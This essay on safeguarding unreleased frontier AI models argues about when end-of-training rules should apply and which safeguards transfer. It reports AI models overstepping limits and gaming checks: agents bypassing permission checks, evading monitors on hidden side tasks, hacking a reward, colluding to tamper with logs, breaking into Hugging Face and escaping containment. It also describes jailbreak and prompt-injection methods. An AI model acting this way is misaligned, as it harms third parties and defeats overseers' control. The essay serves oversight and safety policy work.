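Kwon and Casper expect a messier version of the 12-week example to happen in practice. In their illustration, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff work with it. By March it may be a substantially different system. If the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, it does not have to report any of them as they happen.

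They argue that internal systems are especially prone to this because nothing forces a company to divide the changes into versions. They also describe how such systems fork. A company may make separate copies of one assessed model for reviewing code, planning experiments and generating training data, and then keep adapting each copy independently. There is no natural checkpoint at which to examine all the copies together. There is also no single date when "the model" finished training, since some copies may be finished while others are still changing.

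A developer can also use forks to avoid the comparison with the last assessed version. Suppose the developer in the example starts a new branch every two weeks, gives it a new name, and uses that day's score as its baseline. No branch gains more than 2 points before the next one replaces it, so none needs assessing, but the developer still ends up 12 points ahead. To prevent this, each branch would have to inherit its baseline from its last assessed ancestor.

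Continual learning methods, which let a model keep updating its weights from new material without losing what it learned before, would make the date even harder to find. A model that learned from each day's work would have no final checkpoint while it remained in service. Definitions based on the last training run would never apply to it, and a frozen copy would be out of date within a day. Developers could still date the model's first use and each time its score passed the margin.

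A calendar deadline is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what counts as a major change. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The deadline works best as a backstop. In the invented example, 12 weeks is only 84 days, so the deadline alone would not yet have required a report.

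### More capability without a new model

A definition that handles all of this can still miss capability gains that come from small changes to a finished model or without any change to its weights.

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on narrower material, is the borderline case. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that trains an assessed model on its own codebase, which could make the model much better at navigating the company's systems. If every round of fine-tuning counted as a new end of training, even teaching the model the house style for reports would trigger the rule. But if no fine-tuning counted, a developer could make a helpful-only copy of an assessed model without triggering anything. A short list of changes that always count, such as removing refusal training, would probably work better than a limit on computing, because it can take very little computing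 to make a model more dangerous.

Tools are a clearer case, since the weights stay the same. A model usually works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a way to keep track of a long task. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its staff on whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, which is a threshold in the company's safety framework. None thought it could with the scaffolds available then or soon, but some thought it already could with a sufficiently powerful one.

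The amount of computing a model uses while it works, known as inference compute, also affects how well it performs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Opus 4.6 completed 55.1 percent of them at its lowest effort setting, 61.1 percent at medium and 65.4 percent at the highest. Anthropic lists its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at 59.8 percent. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest added about 10 points, nearly twice the gap between Opus 4.6's highest score and Opus 4.5's score.

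Some developers already take into account that a model's capabilities can vary after training. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computing, and OpenAI tested it separately where it thought this setting could materially change the risks. OpenAI also warned in the GPT-5.5 system card that its results were a lower bound, because longer runs, further fine-tuning or a different scaffold might draw out greater capabilities. For GPT-5.6, it published curves showing performance at different levels of effort instead of a single score.

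According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can require a developer to update its report on a model after changes such as access to additional tools or an increase in inference compute. The developer still judges whether the change is material, so a series of small additions could avoid scrutiny, just as the weekly snapshots do.

Under an end-of-training rule, the developer should therefore run its tests with the best tools and the highest effort available to its staff. A company that tested Opus 4.6 at low effort but let its researchers use it at maximum would have underestimated the model by 10 points on this benchmark, even though the weights were the same. If staff later get a much better scaffold, the old assessment no longer describes what they are using, even if training ended a year ago.

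### Combining the definitions

A rule could name several events and take effect at whichever came first. One version would apply to a checkpoint when anyone, including an AI agent or a member of the training team, first used it for real work. It would also apply when the checkpoint scored more than a set margin above its last assessed ancestor, when a planned reinforcement-learning run ended, or when 90 days had passed since the last assessment of that line of models. A major change in tools or inference compute would also require a new assessment.

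This combined rule would be much harder to avoid than any of the definitions alone. A developer that never declared training finished would escape only the third trigger. To escape them all, it would have to keep the model in training, do no work with it, and stay within both the margin and the 90 days, which would mean giving up most of what makes an unreleased model valuable. The rule would still not prevent theft of an unused checkpoint, so security for the weights would have to start earlier.

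For Mythos Preview, such a rule would have taken effect by 24 February, in time to cover the early versions that caused nearly all the serious incidents in internal use. It would also take effect often. The developer in the 12-week example would face four assessments, and more if it kept several branches going. That seems manageable if safeguards carry over between snapshots and the developer only has to check that they are still adequate. The rule would be unworkable if every trigger required full preparations for a public launch or restarted a waiting period, since the waiting period might never end for a model that improved every few weeks.

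## Which release safeguards make sense for an unreleased model

A developer that has to reassess its model every few weeks can keep up only if most of its safeguards carry over from one checkpoint to the next. Some carry over without extra work. For example, a lock on the weights file works the same way whichever model it contains. Others have to be built from the finished model or tested against it, so they can't be complete on the day training ends. A few mainly stop people who can't access an unreleased model anyway, such as customers who sign up under false names.

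A rule that required every release safeguard as soon as training ends would leave the model idle for weeks or tempt the developer to treat half-finished safeguards as finished. It makes more sense to choose safeguards based on which threat each one addresses inside the company and how early it can be ready.

### Weight security

Developers protect weights by encrypting them, keeping them on few machines and limiting who can read them. Under plans that Anthropic (2026) first published in October 2024, nobody would have permanent high-level access. An employee who needed the weights would get temporary access after giving a reason, using a physical security key and getting a colleague's approval. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company cut the number of people and programs with standing access during 2026 and also set its computing clusters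 to block all outbound traffic by default. Blocking outbound traffic helps protect against outside hackers, dishonest employees and models trying to copy themselves, because all three need a way to get the weights out.

None of this depends on what the model can do, so a developer can have it in place before training starts and apply it unchanged to an unreleased model. But it takes a long time to build. Anthropic's security push began in early April 2026, and most teams had met its targets by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company that started only when training ended might well still be building it at the public launch.

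The release standard has the same gaps when it is applied earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3, the security standard it uses for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. A rule that only moved ASL-3 to the end of training would still not cover the people best placed to steal an unreleased model.

Stronger protection may not come soon. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built a prototype, mostly to find out how much isolation would slow its staff down. It had put less work into the physical security that should accompany an isolated network.

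### Refusal training

Refusal training is the only misuse safeguard that is by definition ready when training ends, because it is part of the weights. For example, Anthropic reports that the fully trained version of Claude Opus 5 refused tasks that tested whether it could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one.

A model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests is not very reliable alone. Anthropic sent the model behind Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, without its filters, and about 5.3 percent of the responses gave some help with the harm. The grading was strict, and many of the responses counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included practical details. When Anthropic added the system prompt from its consumer website, the figure fell to about 0.5 percent. A developer can give an internal model the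 same prompt on the first day, but many staff can rewrite an internal model's system prompt, so the developer would have to lock it for ordinary users.

The model was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. This weakness probably matters more inside a company than outside. An anonymous customer who claims to be an authorised security tester is often lying, but an engineer at Anthropic who says the same thing is usually telling the truth, so the model has little chance of spotting an engineer who isn't. It is safer to check engineers' permissions in a separate system that the model can't overrule.

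Staff should therefore use the refusal-trained model by default, with exceptions for testers and safety researchers who need a helpful-only model. Refusal training does little to prevent a model from causing harm while carrying out an ordinary request.

### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic's hacking filter for Fable 5.1 has two stages. In the first, a small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading some of the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a conversation. If a conversation seems related to hacking, the probe sends it to the second stage, where a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, generated variants that mimicked the jailbreaks (tricks for getting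 around safeguards) that worried it most, and added attacks written by automated attackers.

Of the two stages, the classifier should be easier to reuse on a new model. It works on text, so a developer can train it before the new model exists and use it on any model's conversations. The probe depends on one network's activations. Further training can change what those activations represent, so the developer would at least have to recheck the probe on the final weights and would often have to refit it.

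Experience so far suggests that filters carry over well between similar models. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which it had released twelve weeks earlier. Anthropic also ran an internal test of hacking safeguards in which an automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times and rewind the conversation when the filter blocked it. Fable 5.1's safeguards held up about as well as Fable 5's. But Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for hacking because Fable 5.1 was more capable, accepting that the filter would block some harmless work. Other developers could likewise set an inherited filter to trigger more easily until they have tuned it to the new model.

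Developers need longer to prepare safeguards for a large jump in ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months later. By the time of that release, staff had been using Mythos-class models for fifteen weeks. Those fifteen weeks included work on a newer model, so they only roughly indicate how long the filters took.

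Filters can also fall behind again. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. If a rule had required release-quality filters before any internal use, staff could not have used those models even to improve the filters.

Whether the filters should stay on for staff depends on the subject. Hardly anyone at an AI company needs help growing a dangerous virus, so a biological filter can stay on for nearly everyone. A hacking filter is more disruptive, because securing a company's own software involves many of the same tasks as attacking someone else's. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes Anthropic's warning that Fable 5's precautions could inappropriately hinder its performance.

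Anthropic's public product already includes a possible compromise. On most interfaces, when the filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter triggered so consistently on Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable 5.1 was hardly more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. A developer could do the same for its staff on the first day, even with a crude filter that triggers too often, because a false alarm would give an engineer a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer.

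### Identity checks and account bans

Checking customers' identities and closing their accounts are safeguards against misuse by people outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Before a model is released, it has no outside users whose accounts could be closed, unless the developer has given partners early access.

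A company already knows its staff, so its safeguards for them should focus on what each person is allowed to do. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues suggest separate permissions for using a model, fine-tuning it and reading its weights, with a count of the people who hold each one. Their proposal also covers the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, two companies reported limiting helpful-only models to staff with a research need, and only for a set time. A developer can list who holds each permission while the model is still training.

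AI agents also need their own accounts. If an agent works through an engineer's login, it can do whatever the engineer can do, and its actions are logged as the engineer's. A separate account lets the company give the agent fewer rights and shut it off without locking anybody out. But an agent can get around this separation, as the snapshot of Opus 4.6 did when it found and used another person's access token. Anthropic has since begun requiring its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which should make another person's credential less useful to an agent.

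### A model with write access to company code

Filters on customer use screen for dangerous questions and answers. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow data-processing job. The agent finds that one check takes up most of the time and removes it, but that check was keeping corrupted data out of the next model's training. A filter trained on weapons and malware would not block this exchange, because the engineer asked for nothing harmful and the agent's reply ("the job now runs four times faster") is true.

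Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found milder behaviour of this kind. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. This behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs and seemed aimed at finishing the task rather than at any separate goal.

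Kwon and Casper explain why one more filter would not solve the problem. Given the permissions internal models often have, each step can look acceptable by itself, and no single check, whether a request filter, an output review or an occasional audit, covers the combined effect of the steps.

For an unreleased model, restricting what the model can reach works much better than restricting what people can ask it. The developer can run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. It can keep training code read-only unless a task requires changes, and have someone other than the agent review those changes before they take effect. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues would also ask whether a model can raise its own level of access, and how much of its code goes into production without human review.

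Limiting a model's tools and permissions is a larger job for the developer before release than after. Customers decide what to connect a public product to, but the developer has to make those decisions for internal use. These limits apply to the systems around the model, not its weights, so the developer can set them up and test them with an older model long before the new one is finished.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 are a good argument for doing so. In three cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests run by an outside organisation. The tests deliberately ran the models without their usual hacking safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the environment.

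Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. Within about a month, it had built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A month is quick for this work, but it is a long time to use a powerful new model without such protection.

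One new precaution takes almost no effort. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The models in the July incidents had received a statement of the second kind, which was false and may have led them to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

### Logging and monitoring

Logging means keeping a record of what people ask and what the model does. Monitoring means examining that activity for signs of trouble, either as it happens or afterwards. Logging doesn't depend on the model, so there is no good reason to start it later than first use. An unreleased model probably needs logging more than a public one, because no customers or outside researchers will report odd behaviour.

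In practice, monitoring coverage has been incomplete. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described an incident involving a permission bypass. The company could not confirm part of the incident because it had no monitoring record to check. The personal blog rud.is (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. By the end of August, the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Its roadmap aims for central records of all critical AI development work by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

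The targets of monitoring also have to change. Monitoring of a public product concentrates on customers who want to do harm, but internal monitoring has to cover both misuse by employees and agents that go beyond their task or interfere with the controls around them.

A monitor inherited from the previous model will run on the first day, but the developer has to test it to find out how well it works against a more capable model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to complete a hidden side task during its assigned work without a monitor detecting it. Mythos Preview succeeded in up to 15 percent of attempts when the monitor was Opus 4.6. Anthropic then upgraded the monitor to Opus 4.8. Even against the stronger monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 14 percent of attempts when it could reason at length first, and in 22 percent when it could not. It would presumably have succeeded more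 often against the old monitor.

### Alignment assessment

Developers run alignment assessments to find out whether a model lies, ignores its instructions or causes damage to get a task done. They test the model in many simulated situations, read records of its behavior in real use and sometimes examine its internal calculations. A model can misbehave in these ways whether or not outsiders have access to it, so the assessment is at least as relevant before release as after.

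The difficulty with an assessment is that it needs a model to assess. Anthropic reasonably applied its findings on Mythos 5 to Fable 5, because both are the same underlying model. Applying findings from an earlier checkpoint to the final one is riskier, since behaviour can change fast. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty, so a clean result from the week before would have been out of date.

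Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 outputs, independently each time. After $n$ outputs, the chance of having seen it at least once is $1 - 0.9999^n$, which reaches 95 percent only when $n$ is about 30,000. Automated tests can produce that many outputs quickly, but the behaviour may depend on conditions that occur only in real work, and the final version has hardly been used for real work on the day training ends. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model less.

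Some of the evidence a developer needs before allowing internal use therefore comes from internal use itself. The best solution is probably to widen access in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and to add people and permissions as the evidence grows.

Even a thorough assessment can miss a lot. After investigating the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Anthropic can run these tests on the next model as soon as training ends, or earlier. Adding tests in this way improves safeguards from one model to the next, but they are always best at catching the kinds of problems that have already occurred.

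Some safeguard work can begin before there is a model to assess. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for roughly a month and checked them. It flagged more than 10 percent for faults, including tasks that were broken or that rewarded cheating. To find out what such tasks do, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In later simulations, this model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model behaved much better before the extra training. Faulty tasks made up a far larger share of the experiment's training than they would in a normal run, so the experiment does not show how much harm a few of them cause. It does suggest that checking training tasks is a useful safeguard, and that waiting until training ends to start checking is too late.

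### Jailbreak testing

Before a release, developers pay specialists to try to get past the filters. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The firm did not get a complete working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and also using a second, less capable model.

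Such testing is becoming much faster. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could defeat its biological weapons filters. It then ran an automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. According to Anthropic, the system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. If this holds for other kinds of filter, a developer that already has filters could test them within days of finishing a model.

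For most internal use, developers would learn more from attacking their own internal controls than from testing for jailbreaks. An employee with permission to use a helpful-only model doesn't need a jailbreak, and one without permission might find it easier to borrow a colleague's login. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic also has unreleased models try to break out of its sandboxes so that it can fix any weaknesses they find. The most capable model is best at this, so some of the testing has to wait until that model exists.

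Strangers can reach an unreleased model in one way, through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an AI agent will read and obey them. An internal agent that browses the web is exposed to this even though the attacker has no account and may not know the model exists. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's resistance to such attacks as part of the release tests. It would be sensible to run the prompt injection tests before letting any new model read material from outside the company.

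### Incident response

After a public release, developers often respond to an incident by repairing a filter. Anthropic's 2024 plans include rapidly retraining classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks and temporarily changing the model's instructions during the repair.

The more urgent steps inside the company are to stop the agent, cancel its credentials and preserve the records. If the fault lies in the weights, the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint, as happened with Mythos Preview, which lost three days. It may also have to stop other work. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

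Staff can write and rehearse these procedures while the previous model is in use. The most important detail is probably who has the authority to halt an expensive training run in the middle of the night, and the developer can decide that before the new model exists.

### System cards

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and most of its results come from the final snapshots, so no developer could publish such a document on the day training ends. Much of it would also be little help to people who can't use the model. They may still have an interest in knowing that the model exists, how capable it is and what it is doing.

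Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose four kinds of information about models in internal use: what they can do, what they actually do, which protections apply to them and who is responsible for them. The public would get a summary, while details that could help a competitor or an attacker would go to regulators or auditors. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues would put information about defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because publishing it would help a dishonest employee evade them. To save time, they would let developers cite recent expensive evaluations that still apply instead of repeating them.

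The equivalent of a system card at the end of training would therefore be a short private report that covers the planned uses and the protections already in place, and marks any gaps. The developer could add test results as they arrived.

### Closing the timing gap

Developers can do much of the safeguard work early by using a checkpoint saved a few weeks before training ends. They might fit the probes, run the slow tests and calibrate the monitors on that checkpoint, then repeat a smaller set of tests on the final weights to see whether anything has changed. This saves less time if the final model is much more capable or behaves differently, because developers then have to repeat more of the work.

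Developers can also reuse safeguards from the previous model, and sometimes they plan to. Anthropic intended from the start to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to design protections for later models. Reuse works least well when a new model can do something dangerous that the old one could not, which is also when safeguards matter most. A filter designed for known attack methods may not recognise a new one, and there will be no examples of it from earlier models.

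The developer can hold back any use that depends on an unfinished safeguard. For example, it can keep a model off the open web until its prompt-injection defence has been tested, and withhold write access to training code until the model has had more than a quick alignment review. An end-of-training rule written this way would require weight security, logging and tight permissions as soon as training ends, and the remaining safeguards before wider use.

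| Safeguard | Main threat before release | Ready when training ends? | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Theft by outsiders, insiders or the model itself | Yes, if work began months earlier | Unchanged, but should start before training ends |
| Refusal training | Misuse by staff | Yes, as part of the weights | Unchanged, as the default for staff |
| Misuse classifiers | Misuse by staff | Partly: text classifiers can be, but probes need rechecking | Altered: strict on weapons, with an older model answering flagged hacking requests |
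| Identity checks | Misuse by staff or through borrowed logins | Yes | Altered: levels of access for staff, separate accounts for agents |
| Customer account bans | None, unless outsiders have early access | Yes | Not at all; the company cancels staff or agent access instead |
| Logging | Insiders and misbehaving models | Yes | Unchanged |
| Monitoring | Insiders and misbehaving models | Partly: the old monitor runs, but its reliability is unknown | Altered: covers agents' actions as well as users' requests |
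| Limits on tools and permissions | Misbehaving models | Yes | Altered: much stricter than for a public product |
| Alignment assessment | Misbehaving models | Quick tests within a day or so; the rest needs supervised use | Altered: carried out in stages |
| Jailbreak testing | Prompt injection and weak internal controls | Days afterwards, if automated | Altered: aimed at sandboxes and monitors more than filters |
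| Incident response | All of the above | Yes, if rehearsed | Altered: stops agents and training runs |
| Published system card | Lack of outside scrutiny | No | Altered: a short private report first, with a public summary later |

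## Access without safeguards for testing and safety research

An end-of-training rule without exceptions would block the tests it depends on. A developer has to measure what a finished model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs, and some of those measurements only work with safeguards switched off. Other testers have to attack the safeguards one at a time, and some safety researchers need a model deliberately made to misbehave. The rule therefore needs an exemption, but writing one is difficult because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during the kind of test it would have to allow.

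### What testers need switched off

Suppose a model can complete a fraction $c$ of the tasks in some dangerous field, and refuses a fraction $r$ of them at random. Its score is then $c(1-r)$. A checkpoint that can do 60 percent of the tasks but refuses half of them scores 30 percent, while a later checkpoint that can do 90 percent but refuses 70 percent scores 27 percent. The score has fallen even though the model has become much more dangerous if someone bypasses its refusals.

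Testers could leave refused tasks out of the calculation, but that only works if refusals are random. A well-trained model refuses the most harmful requests most often, so testers would be measuring its ability on the mild ones.

Developers remove safeguards that would interfere with their tests. OpenAI runs its hacking tests without the filters that normally block such work, because it wants to know the most a model can do. A model without filters may still have safety training, so it isn't necessarily a helpful-only model. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests had no misuse filters or monitoring but still had their safety training. An exemption that permitted "testing without safeguards" and didn't specify which safeguards would cover both setups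 and several others.

The helpful-only version is also unsuitable for some tests. To find out whether a model will exceed its permissions at work, a developer should test the version its staff will use, with the same tools and instructions. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who suspects that companies' published tests may not have represented how they used their models.

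Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, need versions of a model both with and without safeguards, so that they can tell whether a safeguard worked or the model didn't know the answer. They may also want to remove safeguards one at a time, since a strong filter can hide that the monitor behind it catches nothing. OpenAI made custom configurations for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to product fixes and further training for some of OpenAI's filters.

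Alignment researchers sometimes go further and train a model to have a known flaw. They can then test whether a monitor or an alignment assessment finds the flaw, or study how it arose. Anthropic's experiment with 80 tasks that rewarded cheating studied how a flaw arose. Under an end-of-training rule, every such model counts as newly trained. It should fail its alignment assessment because its flaw is deliberate, so a rule that required it to pass would prohibit the experiment.

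Much of this research can use small or old models that a frontier rule would not cover. The exemption matters for questions that depend on a frontier model's abilities, such as whether a monitor can catch a model that is good at hiding what it does.

### What OpenAI's models were doing when they attacked Hugging Face

In several published accounts of the July 2026 incident, OpenAI has consistently said that the models were being tested with reduced safeguards and that the model that did most of the damage was unreleased.

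That model was an internal research prototype about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", which suggested a launch was coming. A week later, the company clarified that it had never intended to release the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. It had apparently already been released, since OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release was involved.

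The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and switched off its hacking filters. Both choices make sense for a test of maximum hacking ability.

Two protections available to OpenAI's customers were also missing: the standing instructions they get, which tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model they can use to review risky actions before they run. The monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble was absent as well, although OpenAI was already using it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents.

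A test of hacking ability doesn't seem to require leaving the monitor off. A monitor that reads the reasoning and alerts a person doesn't change the score unless the person stops the run, and a person should stop a run that has reached another company's servers. Whether to keep the action reviewer on is a harder question, because it might block legitimate moves inside the exercise, and the standing instructions are harder still. OpenAI's later experiment suggests that these instructions, together with the surrounding software, greatly reduce attacks on infrastructure. Testers should keep them if they leave scores on the permitted tasks unchanged. If scores fall, testers may need some runs without them, in a more tightly controlled environment.

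The test's tasks and time limits were also unusual. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board they used to cooperate. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the cooperation. The same model, with the same filters missing, might have caused much less trouble on solvable tasks with a modest time limit.

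OpenAI had several chances to stop testing. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal server, took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems followed between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. Staff may well have been reassured to learn that the odd behaviour came from a hacking test, which should have worried them.

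According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to examine the agents' behaviour. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board and worked for days on getting the scoring system to accept cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs.

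OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security failure, but by September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributed the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This matters when exempting testing and safety research from safeguards, because limiting access to trustworthy testers would not have prevented the attack.

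### Terms of an exemption

A sensible exemption would resemble a permit for a particular job. It would specify the checkpoint, the purpose, the people and the safeguards to remove, and all other safeguards would stay on. The table compares a hypothetical permit for a hacking test with what OpenAI did.

| Term | Possible permit for a hacking test | OpenAI in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure the model's maximum ability on a named set of tasks | Much the same |
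| Safeguards off | Hacking filters and refusals | Also ran without production instructions, action review and reasoning monitors |
| People | Named testers, and someone outside their team who can stop the run | On-call staff advised in June against the need to stop |
| Environment | No route to the internet, direct or indirect | Blocked direct access, but a shared service offered an indirect route |
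| Logs | Live review, with records that the agents cannot alter | Detected suspicious activity six days after the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Limits | An end date, a cap on computing per task, and an acceptable way to give up | Allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do |
| Weights | Encrypted, with access only for the test | Encrypted and restricted the prototype after the incident |

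Isolation is probably the hardest of these terms to meet. After July, OpenAI began putting risky work behind two separate layers of network controls, but on 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. The following month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had its own strongest models attack offline test environments. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that should keep a program away from the real one) and new routes to the internet.

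OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal use of models with tools. A permit should require both isolation and monitoring, since a developer confident in its sandbox will be tempted to treat monitoring as optional.

Anthropic's incidents are a good reason to review test logs promptly. The earliest dated from April, but the company found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs had reached real organisations. The logs had contained enough evidence to reveal the problem for about three months, but nobody had reviewed the relevant ones. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the incidents either.

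Automated review can help with that volume, but Chan told reporters that the AI tools investigators used on the OpenAI agents' records were "super, super unreliable". Someone also has to act on what the tools find. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers. That means the person who wants to continue has to justify doing so, which is appropriate for a model without its usual protections.

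Listing the approved testers gives only limited control, because one tester can start hundreds of agents. The permit should also limit how many agents may run and which credentials they can use, and it should name whoever is responsible for checking the test environment. The false statement about internet access in Anthropic's tests came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, and each could reasonably have assumed that the other had checked.

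An end date stops a helpful-only model made for a two-week test from becoming a team's everyday assistant. Keeping the model is tempting because one that never refuses is convenient. Kwon and Casper observe that companies use such models for ordinary research and development, and this exemption should not cover that practice. If a badly tuned filter keeps blocking an engineer's work, the company should improve the filter instead of exempting the engineer from it.

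When the permit expires, the developer should delete the helpful-only copy or store it securely. The copy needs more protection than the ordinary version because anyone who steals it gets a model that already complies with any request. The developer can also give it up much more easily than the frontier model itself, since it can usually make another helpful-only copy from the same base later.

### Access for outside evaluators

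Outside evaluators are third parties, so under a literal reading of the end-of-training rule, giving them a model could count as external deployment. The developer would then need its full release safeguards in place before outside evaluators could help test those safeguards. The exemption should explicitly cover these evaluators on the same terms as staff.

Early access has older precedents. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access for several months to snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. By comparing snapshots, red-teamers can tell which risks a safeguard removed and which were never there, which they can't learn from the final model alone.

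Frontier models have since become much more dangerous to share, so developers have reason to keep evaluators on site. The METR and Redwood team worked on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, though the team wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also chose the period they would examine, 7 to 13 July, which left out the early signs of trouble in May and June. Six days under those limits were enough to learn a good deal about the agents' behaviour, but the inspection was not open-ended. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company as inspectors, would have a broader job.

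Anthropic was discussing wider access for METR's review of Anthropic's incidents, with all the transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. A transcript records only one run, but an evaluator who can run the model can repeat the task with a monitor on, or with clearer instructions, and find out which missing safeguard made the difference.

Access for testing should stay separate from early access for customers, such as the trusted partners for whom Anthropic lifted some of Mythos 5's safeguards. A partner that uses the model to defend its own network may find and report flaws, but it is still a customer. If the testing exemption covered such partners, a company could call any favoured customer a tester.

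### Research that is both safety and capability work

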